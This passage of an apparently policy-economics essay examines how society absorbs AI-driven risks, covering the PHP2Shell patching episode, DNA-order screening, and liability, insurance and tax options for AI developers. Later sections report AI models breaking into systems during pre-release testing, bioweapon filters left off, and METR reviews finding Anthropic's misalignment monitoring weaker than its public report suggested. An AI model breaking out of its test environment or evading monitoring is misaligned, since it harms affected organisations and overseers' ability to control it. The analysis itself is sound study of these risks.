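The day after the release, the search company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on the internet still running affected versions and about 1 million running a fixed one (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Only about 2.4% had updated.

Filters provided some of the protection. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company's filter for suspicious requests was running almost four hours before PHP released its fix. But most of the protection seems to have come from an old technique called address space layout randomisation, which shuffles the locations of programs and data in a computer's memory so that an attacker who wants to corrupt a particular spot doesn't know where it is. Most of the attack programs in circulation worked only in laboratory conditions, where randomisation was off or the server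 had an unusual setup.

I think this is the best point in favour of adaptation in the episode, because defences like memory shuffling need no warning time. The engineers who built it into operating systems had never heard of these flaws or the models that found them, yet it protected millions of servers whose owners had done nothing.

It isn't permanent, though. Greig reports that the security firm VulnCheck had developed a way round it, with considerable effort. Somebody had also built a scanner that finds vulnerable servers, so attackers may already have had lists of targets in case a reliable method appeared. Whittaker thought it lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. Amazon had seen attempts to exploit them as early as 17 October, which suggests that some attackers had stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*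 (Arghire, 2026) reports that a further flaw reopened the same route in November.

Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. The mild outcome doesn't settle this, because people had to decide before they knew how things would turn out. Suppose closing a website for a day costs its owner $20,000 and a break-in would cost $1m. Closing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%. Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to succeed much faster than they did, so 2% was not a foolish estimate at the time. Each owner who closed would still have lost $20,000 guarding against a danger that mostly didn't appear.

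### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

The models that find flaws can also help repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to favour defenders, who can search their own programs before an attacker does. Once people install the repair, an attacker has to find another flaw to use against them. The two PHP bugs had been there for more than a decade, and fixing them made the web safer. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5* (2026) lists similar successes in browsers, including ten exploitable flaws in Apple's Safari.

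But somebody has to check each report, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives an idea of the volume. Dozens of engineers, working with OpenAI's models and the maintainers of free software, found hundreds of bugs in the first week, submitted 64 proposed changes to the code, and filed 51 reports across 19 projects. Many AI findings look plausible but are wrong, and the maintainers have to sort them out.

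Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer tool cURL, had complained loudly about the flood of AI-generated reports. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* reports that cURL joined the programme, in which security engineers help maintainers check suspected flaws. The PHP Foundation has less help than its importance would suggest, as its director told Reuters that it had one full-time employee. Whittaker adds that bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies do not pay for their share of the use.

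| Task in the PHP case | Who did it | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaws | Calif and Wiz | OpenAI (for Calif's audit) and Google |
| Writing the fix | PHP's maintainers, with technical support from companies | Mostly the maintainers and the foundation's donors |
| Installing it | Web hosts and website owners | The same hosts and owners |
| Closing services in the meantime | Banks, airlines, broadcasters and others | Those organisations and their customers |

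Installing the fix is probably the most expensive of these tasks apart from the closures, because so many people have to do it. If each of the 41 million affected services needed 15 minutes from a technician who earns $40 an hour, the total would be $410m, though the true cost may be much lower because a host can update thousands of sites at once. It would be unfair to charge all of it to AI developers, since PHP's own programmers made the mistakes and somebody might have found a way to exploit them eventually. But AI made the flaws dangerous sooner, and it is making many other old flaws dangerous at about the same time.

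OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its security programme for defenders who lack resources. This access is less useful to overworked maintainers, who already receive too many results, than to defenders with time to act on them. The subsidy will also cost OpenAI less than $1 billion because it comes as OpenAI's own product, and some recipients will become customers.

A software fix protects people only once they install it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as those that let staff log in from home. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and took a median of 32 days. But the security company Mandiant found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023.

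Suppose that a million servers follow the same pattern. Their owners will eventually update 540,000 of them, half within 32 days and half of the rest in each further 32 days, and will never update the other 460,000. The number still exposed after $t$ days is

$$U(t) = 460{,}000 + 540{,}000 \times 2^{-t/32}.$$

| First attack arrives | Servers still exposed |
|---|---|
| After 63 days | 598,000 |
| After 5 days | 945,000 |
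| Immediately | 1,000,000 |

Defenders had therefore lost most of their warning time by 2023, before models could do much hacking. If AI removes the last five days, only another 55,000 servers will be exposed. AI can do more harm by revealing more flaws to attackers, since each flaw leaves some servers exposed that nobody will ever update. Automatic updates would help more than longer warnings because they reach the 460,000 servers that would otherwise stay unpatched.

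### Who should hear about a flaw first?

Early access gives some defenders a head start, but every additional insider makes a leak more likely. If each organisation that knows the secret has a 1% chance of letting it out, independently of the others, the chance that it holds among $n$ of them is

$$0.99^{n}.$$

It is about 61% with 50 insiders and about 13% with 200, so it makes sense to start with the companies that protect the most websites, as the PHP coalition did. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, called the process a model in some ways, although it broke down at the last moment.

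Under this arrangement, a small charity running its own website learns of the danger at the same time as attackers do. After the PHP episode, OpenAI published a five-stage plan for future cases that lets maintainers decide who learns first (described in Zorz (2026), *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Maintainers know their users better than OpenAI does, but they will face pressure from large companies that want to be told first, and some of those companies pay the maintainers' salaries.

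The same problem arises with access to the models. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes giving security companies trusted access to the company's most capable models so that they can pass the benefits on to other organisations. This lengthens Toner's buffer for everyone those security companies serve, but firms with no security supplier, which are probably the easiest to attack, gain the least.

### Screening orders for DNA

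Defenders are better placed in biology because few laboratories make long stretches of DNA themselves. Most order them from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works whether the customer got the idea from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague, so it fits the adaptation argument well.

AI can make the comparison harder, because protein-design models can propose versions of a known protein that have different sequences. Wittmann and colleagues, in a 2025 paper in *Science*, found that existing screening software did not reliably recognise AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They worked with the software's makers on an update before publishing. The updated tools caught on average about 97% of the versions predicted by computer to be most likely to work like the originals. Nobody made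 the proteins, so these predictions were not tested in the lab.

As with PHP, specialists found a weakness and repaired it before most people knew, and a single update improved screening for every company that installed it. But the protection depends on the companies that don't screen, which has no parallel among web servers.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this difference in 1983. He imagined an island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the whole island is only as safe as its laziest resident makes it. In other cases the best effort counts, as when several people look for a cure and one success is enough for all. If $x_i$ is the effort of person $i$, the protection everyone gets is

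$$\text{weakest link: } \min(x_1,\dots,x_n), \qquad \text{best shot: } \max(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Writing the PHP fix was a best-shot problem, so one small foundation could do it for most of the web. Installing the fix falls between a best-shot and a weakest-link problem, since each owner mainly protects their own site. DNA screening is close to a pure weakest-link problem. Suppose 19 of 20 companies catch 97% of dangerous orders and the twentieth doesn't screen. If dangerous orders went to companies at random, the industry would catch about 92% of them. But a person who wants something dangerous will look for the twentieth company, and everyone who might fall ill then depends on it.

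Competition makes this worse, because staff have to investigate suspicious orders, honest customers dislike the delay, and a company that skips the checks can charge less. That is a good reason to make screening compulsory, but governments have been slow to do so. In 2024 the United States required buyers spending federal research money to use companies that screen orders. A May 2025 executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace those rules, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Britain has published voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding requirements as part of a law on biotechnology.

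Screening also works well alongside developers' own safeguards. Suppose filtering a model's training data would stop 80% of the people who might misuse it, and screening stops 97% of the rest. Then only 0.6% get through (0.2 × 0.03). This assumes the two defences fail independently, which is too optimistic, because a trained biologist is more likely to get past both. Still, anyone who proposes relying on screening alone has to explain why filtering isn't worth its fairly low cost.

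### Harm that nobody can undo

A defence that fails once in 100,000 attempts would be excellent for websites. If each break-in costs $50,000, 200,000 attempts would cause about two break-ins and $100,000 of damage. The same failure rate would be far worse for a pathogen that could do $1 trillion of damage, because each attempt would carry an expected loss of $10m. Defenders could also study the two successful attacks on GreyNoise's decoys, whereas a first successful biological attack could begin an epidemic.

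Remedies for a pandemic also take longer than remedies for a cyberattack. A company with good backups can restore its computers in days or weeks. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extremely fast by past standards, but millions of people caught the disease in the meantime. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of 100 days for the next pandemic. Even that is longer than the two months the PHP coalition had, and vaccines can't help people who have already died. For harms like this, money spent beforehand on screening or better building ventilation is worth much more than money spent afterwards.

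Many of the people at risk can't choose these defences themselves. A hospital patient can't update the hospital's software, and someone who lives near an airport can't inspect DNA orders in another country. They depend on a chain of organisations, each of which weighs its own costs.

Nobody knows how well prepared most countries are. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by collecting indicators of how exposed a country is, how well it could cope with a sudden shock, and what it is doing to reduce the danger in the longer run. In a trial on Australia, they found gaps, for example in medical stockpiles and the government's own security practices. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no agreed standard and no other country to compare it with. They also found no cybersecurity index that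 published enough detail to be useful.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DNA screening and cyberattack response plans among the measures that could help society absorb AI-related shocks, but it found limited evidence of how well they work. Some evidence would be easy to collect. Censys could count unpatched servers within a day of the PHP release, and an inspector could send harmless test orders to every DNA company to see which ones notice.

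## Can taxes or liability make developers bear the cost?

The banks that suspended services during the PHP scare paid for the interruption themselves, and small firms that now need better security have to pay for that too. A government could shift part of these costs to AI developers by taxing them or by letting the people they harm sue for damages. Either method could also prevent harm, because a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. But both methods depend on charging the right developer roughly the right amount, which is much harder for some AI harms than for others.

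### When do lawsuits work better than rules?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability leaves safety decisions to the company, so it works best when the company understands the risk better than a regulator does, as frontier developers usually do. For example, only Anthropic could search its own test records for break-ins. But its pre-release checks had missed how recklessly its models could behave. A government may also know things a developer doesn't, such as what a hostile group is trying to build. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that a better-informed regulator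 can make up for firms that take too little care because they underestimate a danger.

Developers can pay for most of the harm so far. OpenAI, for example, could easily afford Hugging Face's repairs. Ability to pay becomes a problem if the harm is catastrophic or the developer is a small company with few assets.

The chance of a lawsuit is where liability for AI looks weakest. A person who loses money to a fraudulent email can't tell which model wrote it, and a firm that buys extra security as a precaution has nobody in particular to sue. Courts can partly make up for this with larger awards, as Shavell explains in *Liability for accidents* (2008). If victims of a harm $h$ hold the injurer liable only a fraction $q$ of the time, damages of

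$$\frac{h}{q}$$

make the injurer's expected payment equal to the harm. When one victim in ten can trace a $1m loss to its source, that one should receive $10m. The method requires a decent estimate of $q$, though, and no award is large enough if nobody can trace the harm at all.

Liability saves on running costs because the legal system acts only after somebody suffers harm, while a regulator needs staff every year. But the cases themselves are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Small losses may never lead to a case. If a faulty model costs each of a million people $50, none of them will hire a lawyer, and the developer has no legal reason to spend even $500,000 to prevent $50m of harm.

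Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and direct regulation suits major hazards to health or the environment. A frontier developer can cause both kinds of harm, so neither method alone will be enough.

### A harm with a list of victims

Liability worked unusually well for authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. In 2025 the company agreed to pay them $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The Rio Times reported in November 2026 that the settlement had received final approval in July.

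The authors had several advantages. The libraries' catalogues listed the books, so lawyers could match the titles with registered copyrights and find the owners. It was clear who had made the copies. American law sets damages for each infringed work, at least $750 and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so the authors did not have to prove how many sales they had lost. A class action, which covers everybody with a similar claim in one case, spread the legal costs. If a jury had awarded the maximum at trial, Anthropic would have owed more than $70 billion.

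Buying the same books at $20 a copy would have cost about $10m, so a developer that expects a similar case to succeed has a strong reason to buy its books. But the judge had already ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which requires no permission. Anthropic's payment was for the piracy and did not cover any income that authors may lose to models trained on their work.

People who live near the Memphis turbines would find it much harder to prove their case. If local residents had 100 serious asthma attacks in a year and the turbines caused 20 of them, no patient could show that theirs was one of the 20. Courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 100 patients would lose and the company would pay nothing. If the turbines caused 60 attacks, all 100 patients might win, and the company would pay for 40 attacks that it did not cause. Shavell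 defends the requirement to prove causation because a firm that had to pay for every illness in its area might close even when its products were worth the harm.

A court can also divide damages among developers according to the probability that each caused the harm. In 1980 California's highest court allowed women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, to recover from its manufacturers according to market share, because the women could not identify whose pills their mothers had taken. A court could treat victims of AI-assisted fraud similarly. But AI models, unlike the pills, differ from one another. The developer of a popular model with good safeguards might pay most of the damages for fraud that criminals commit with an obscure model, which would give neither developer much reason to improve its safeguards.

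### How far do new liability laws reach?

Legislators can make cases easier to bring. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

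These rules should help people injured by a faulty medical chatbot. They do much less for the outsiders in the cases documented so far. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses, or discrimination or privacy breaches by themselves. It also exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. Courts will have to decide whether a model that helps a criminal is "defective". The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

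US senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from some claims over tools that professionals such as doctors use, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. Both bills will lapse if Congress has not passed them by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027. Meanwhile, victims rely mainly on existing state law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide.

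State courts would also have to choose a standard of liability. Under negligence, the usual standard, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes. Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because it exempts common activities however dangerous they are. Using AI models is now common, but only a few companies train frontier models, so whether strict liability applies may depend on which activity a judge considers.

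### When the harm exceeds what the developer is worth

Easier proof doesn't help if the company cannot pay. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. If a developer spends $x$ on precautions, an accident has probability $p(x)$ and does harm $h$. Society would like the developer to minimise the total of precautions and expected harm:

$$x + p(x)\,h.$$

A developer with assets $A$ can lose no more than those assets, so if $A$ is smaller than $h$, it minimises

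$$x + p(x)\,A.$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $10tn of harm, and a $30bn precaution would halve that chance. The developer is worth $1.75tn, about what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $100bn | $17.5bn |
| Expected loss with it | $50bn | $8.75bn |
| Saving | $50bn | $8.75bn |
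| Saving minus the $30bn cost | $20bn | −$21.25bn |

The developer declines the precaution, even though it would certainly be sued and lose. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer were worth at least $6tn. These figures also overstate the effect of liability, because a company's market value is mostly a forecast of future profits, which would largely disappear after such a disaster. If victims could recover only $200bn, the precaution would save the developer just $1bn. In the very worst cases, there might be no functioning court to hear their claims.

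Limited assets also distort the decision whether to build the model at all. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a utility with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, if the risky model is worth $60bn and the developer can collect all of it, the developer will build it without the precaution and expect to keep $42.5bn. Society would be better off without the model, because even the safer version costs $80bn, counting the precaution and the expected harm.

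Shavell found that the negligence rule reduces the problem of too little care. A developer that takes the required precaution escapes liability, whereas under strict liability it only becomes less likely to pay. In the example, meeting the standard would save the developer the full $17.5bn. That is still less than the precaution's $30bn cost, but a developer worth $3tn would have enough at stake to take it, half the worth needed under strict liability. But a court has to know what adequate care would have been, and Shavell notes in *Liability for accidents* that some choices, such as research and development, are hard to include in that judgment. A careful developer also pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it may still train too many dangerous models.

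Liability can still support regulation when it is too weak to work alone. A regulator that cannot distinguish risky developers from safe ones has to set a single standard, which will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. In Shavell's 1983 model, firms that are also liable for harm will exceed the standard if they know they are unusually risky, so the regulator can lower it and save the safer firms some expense. But if firms can't pay for enough of the harm or are seldom sued, none will do more than the standard requires, and lowering it will only reduce safety. Catastrophic AI risk probably meets at least one of these conditions, but break-ins during testing do not.

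### Could insurance cover the gap?

A developer could buy insurance for harm it couldn't afford to compensate, but it has little reason to. If it insured the whole $10tn, 82.5% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on others. Governments can require insurance, as most do for drivers.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) shows that the effect of compulsory insurance on a developer's care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. For example, suppose a small developer with $50m in assets has a model with a 2% chance of doing $1bn of damage, and a $5m safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $50m, so the safeguard reduces its expected liability from $1m to just $500,000, and it leaves the safeguard out. With compulsory cover for the full $1bn, a fair premium would be $20m,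 or $10m with the safeguard, so the developer installs it. But if the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard is there, installing it doesn't lower the premium. The developer then has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the damage.

AI models are harder for insurers to assess than sprinkler systems, because even developers cannot reliably predict from tests how their models will behave after release. Compulsory insurance can also exclude firms that ought to operate. A company with $15m in the bank could not pay a $20m premium, even if its model would later produce $40m of benefits. Shavell therefore thought it may well be best to require less than full cover.

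The main obstacle to requiring the largest developers to carry insurance is the size of the risk. The insurance broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had about $715bn of capital at the end of 2024, so an insurer that promised to cover $10tn in damages would be unable to pay. Requiring a developer worth $1.75tn to carry $500m of insurance would change little, because the developer can already pay a claim of that size.

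Nuclear power offers a partial model for AI liability. Each American reactor must have $500m of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the operators of all the reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16bn. Such a fund gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety, which could be useful among AI developers that now mostly compete. But American law limits the industry's liability to that total, so the public would bear much of the cost of an accident that far exceeded it.

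The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) links these efforts to uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Insurers can usually absorb one large loss, but a fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Such exclusions also affect companies that only use AI. A deployer that loses its cover may choose its models more carefully, but if something goes wrong, it or its victims will bear a loss that an insurer would previously have shared.

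### Paying for near misses

Because a court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts impose punitive damages after smaller accidents if the developer's conduct could easily have led to something much worse.

The earlier example shows how large these awards would have to be. The developer ignores $8.25tn of the possible $10tn harm, which at a probability of 1% is an expected loss of $82.5bn. Let there also be a 20% chance of a warning accident that does $100m of damage. Punitive damages after that accident would have to be

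$$\frac{\$82.5\text{bn}}{0.2} = \$412.5\text{bn}.$$

The developer could just about pay this. If the $30bn precaution halves the chance of both accidents, it now saves the developer $50bn, made up of the original $8.75bn and $41.25bn in expected punitive damages. This equals society's saving and exceeds the precaution's cost, so the developer takes the precaution.

But the punitive award would be more than 4,000 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, so courts might strike down the award even if legislation allowed it. A jury would also have to estimate the chance and cost of a disaster that did not happen. If it put the chance at 0.1% rather than 1%, the right award would fall by 90%.

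Large punitive damages might also lead developers to suppress the warnings without reducing the risk. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, and a company that expected a $400bn award against it might decide not to search. Such damages would therefore need to come with a legal duty to investigate and report incidents, and probably with much lower awards against companies that do so promptly.

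### Why a tax on computing power misses its target

A tax doesn't require a victim to prove anything, and the government can collect it before any harm occurs. It could be based on computing power or sales, which are fairly easy to measure but not closely related to the harm.

Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, identified faults in taxing an activity rather than the damage it does. Two developers might each spend $1bn on computing, with one doing $50m of damage to outsiders and the other $350m. A 20% tax on that spending would charge each developer $200m. The $400m raised would equal the total damage, but the careful developer would pay four times the damage it did, and the careless one would pay $150m less than the damage it did.

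The tax also gives neither developer a reason to take precautions. If the careless developer spent $20m on a safeguard that prevented $200m of its damage, its tax bill would stay the same. Under liability, even if only half of the damage led to successful lawsuits, the safeguard would save it $100m in compensation. Some precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, would increase the tax because they use computing power.

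A tax on sales has different gaps. It would miss the harm from models that broke into companies during testing, because those tests brought in no revenue. A developer that gives away an open-weight model may also have no sales to tax, although people can use the model for fraud as easily as a paid one.

Taxes work better when each unit does about the same damage and victims would struggle to prove who caused it. Shavell thought air pollution often fits. An official can measure the nitrogen oxides from a turbine and charge for each tonne, and the owner can cut the bill by installing better pollution controls. Such a charge would have targeted the pollution in Memphis much more precisely than a tax on the computers the turbines power.

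Shavell found that the best combination applies liability in full and uses a tax only for the harm that lawsuits miss. If $D$ is the expected damage and $q$ is the chance that victims sue successfully, the tax should be

$$t = (1-q)\,D.$$

If expected damage is $100m and lawsuits cover 60% of it, the tax would be $40m, assuming the developer can pay any damages a court awards.

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe might be able to pay a tax on the chance of one. In the earlier example, the tax would be $100bn, or $50bn if officials could confirm that the developer had taken the precaution. But $100bn is more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and no official could defend the 1% estimate behind it. If the true figure were 0.1%, the right tax would be $10bn, and a tax of $100bn might close a company that society would rather keep.

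Governments may also want to tax AI to raise money, whether or not the tax changes developers' behaviour. The money could compensate people who can't identify whom to sue, pay the maintainers of free software, or fund a regulator. A crude tax is less of a problem for these purposes, as long as the rate is too low to discourage much useful activity.

### A dominant developer may already charge too much

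Taxing AI has another possible cost. A company with little competition keeps its price high, so fewer people use its product than would be best for society. A tax raises the price further. Economists describe the company's choice with Lerner's rule, in which $P$ is the price, $MC$ is the marginal cost of serving one more customer, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly customers react to price. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, added a term $M$ for the company's motives:

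$$\frac{P-MC}{P}=\frac{M}{\varepsilon}.$$

$M$ is 1 for a company that cares only about profit. It is lower for a company that also cares about the public's welfare, and zero for one that cares only about efficiency, which would charge no more than marginal cost. Concern about disrupting people's jobs raises $M$, because selling less AI gives workers more time to adjust.

With a marginal cost of $10 and $\varepsilon$ equal to 3, a company that seeks only profit charges $15, while a company with an $M$ of one half charges $12. Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming in each case that an AI could do the work at half the cost of a human. A profit-seeking monopolist would at first charge 32% above marginal cost, rising to 50% as workers left for other jobs and stopped competing with it. A company that gave substantial weight to overall welfare would charge about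 15% above marginal cost at first and 20% later.

Giving extra weight to poorer households hardly changed these prices. Protecting low-paid jobs turned out to be a poor way of helping the poorest households, because many of those households have no earnings and many low-paid workers live with better-paid people. The average cashier, for instance, belongs to a household near the middle of the income distribution. Lehr and Restrepo therefore opposed taxing AI to protect workers. A monopolist already restricts its use, and a tax would take it away from still more customers for little benefit. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.)

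The model omits catastrophic and social risks by design, so it doesn't show that taxing harm to outsiders would be a mistake, but it does suggest that the tax should be smaller than the harm. The next table adds an external harm to the $10 example. A profit-seeking monopolist would charge one and a half times its marginal cost plus any tax, and the ideal price equals the marginal cost plus the harm.

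| Harm to outsiders per unit | Ideal price | Price without a tax | Best tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $12 | $15 | −$2 (a subsidy) |
| $5 | $15 | $15 | 0 |
| $8 | $18 | $15 | $2 |

If each unit does $8 of damage, an $8 tax would raise the price to $27, far above the ideal $18. Even a small tax would make the outcome worse if each unit does only $2 of damage.

The market power objection weakens as competition increases, as Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge. A developer whose customers can switch to a cheap open-weight model cannot keep its price far above cost. The objection also applies mainly to charges that rise with each sale. Damages for a break-in during testing don't make it more expensive to serve the next customer, so even a monopolist has no reason to raise its price in response. Market power is therefore a weak argument against making developers pay for accidents in their own laboratories,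 though it is a good one against a broad tax on AI use.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Charging for harm also assumes that the developer has a realistic idea of what it will have to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues asked what happens when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a release would earn the developer $10m. The regulator sees a 10% chance of $200m in damage, an expected loss of $20m. The developer puts the chance at only 2%, so it expects to pay $4m and goes ahead, even though the law would make it pay for any damage in full. If it agreed with the regulator's estimate, it would expect to pay more than it earned and would not release.

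The regulator could instead charge $20m in advance, based on its own estimate. That would prevent the release, but trying the model on a small group first might be useful for finding out who is right. In Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model, a developer can test its product on some users in the first period and release or withdraw it in the second. Testing on more users makes it more likely that everyone will learn how harmful the product is, but it also makes the harm more widespread.

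The best number of testers depends on Λ, the expected later benefit per person from having the information, divided by the expected net harm from each tester now. Let $N$ be the population and $\kappa$ the number of testers that would make learning certain. If the chance of learning from $\mu$ testers is the square root of $\mu/\kappa$, the best number is

$$\mu = \kappa\left(\frac{\Lambda N}{2\kappa}\right)^{2}.$$

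With a population of 100 million, a $\kappa$ of 10 million and a Λ of 0.02, the regulator would choose 100,000 testers, for a 10% chance of learning the answer. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it values the test more. If its Λ is twice as high, it wants 400,000 testers, even if it pays a tax equal to the regulator's estimate of the harm, because it still disagrees with the regulator about how much the test is worth.

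The regulator could correct the tax if it knew what each developer believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate can be right only on average, so some developers will test too widely and others not widely enough.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend direct limits on release. If the expected harm is small, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it caps the number of testers, then uses the test results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. In their model, this produces the best outcome without the regulator knowing what the developer believes. It also works when the developer can't pay for all the damage, whereas charging for harm afterwards does not.

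The recommendation depends heavily on whose estimate of the danger is right. Guerreiro and colleagues evaluate every outcome using the regulator's beliefs and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. A regulator that overestimated the danger would block useful products, and this would count as a success in their model. The regulator also needs enough expertise to set the limit and interpret the results, which Guerreiro and colleagues assume it has.

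This form of testing is best at revealing harms common enough to appear among a limited number of users. A trial with 100,000 people could show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it would probably miss a one-in-a-billion request that led to a biological attack. The paper's model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which would make a small trial fairly safe. But in the break-ins of 2026, the AI systems did damage without any public users.

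Withdrawal also has to be possible. A developer can shut down a model it hosts after a bad trial, but it can't recall open weights. When a release is irreversible, a regulator following Guerreiro and colleagues' rule makes a single decision, permitting the release only if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

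## What limits regulators in practice?

The regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model knows enough to cap a trial of a new product and interpret the results. Real agencies get much of their information from the developers they oversee, often after an AI model is in use, and foreign companies make some of the most capable models. Developers also spend heavily to influence the rules. More money and stronger powers would help with many, but not all, of these difficulties.

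### What can an outsider learn about a developer?

METR, the evaluator that Anthropic and OpenAI brought in after the break-ins of 2026, has seen more of Anthropic's evidence than most regulators are likely to. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

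The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency with only the public version would probably have agreed that the risk was low, but with too much confidence.

How much an agency can learn from a reassuring report depends on how often a developer with a serious fault would write the same thing. Let $f$ be the chance of a serious fault before anyone reads the report, $a$ the chance that a developer with the fault reports low risk, and $b$ the chance that a developer without it does. After a report of low risk, the chance of a fault is

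$$\frac{f\,a}{f\,a+(1-f)\,b}.$$

Suppose the initial chance of a fault, $f$, is 10%, and the chance that a developer without the fault reports low risk, $b$, is 95%. If a developer with the fault would still report low risk 80% of the time, a low-risk report lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 8.6%. If the agency can also check test records and incident logs, so that a developer with the fault would pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to 3.4%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an agency with less access than METR should hardly change its mind when a developer describes its own model as safe.

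The developer may be honest but unaware of the fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in the same August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations. Outside scrutiny can also help a developer find problems it had missed, as when Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while gathering records to share with METR.

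Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither. It has since given METR more access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

METR reported on the new arrangement in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid revealing anything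 that could speed up other developers. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, for safety as well as for profit, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had seen the evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

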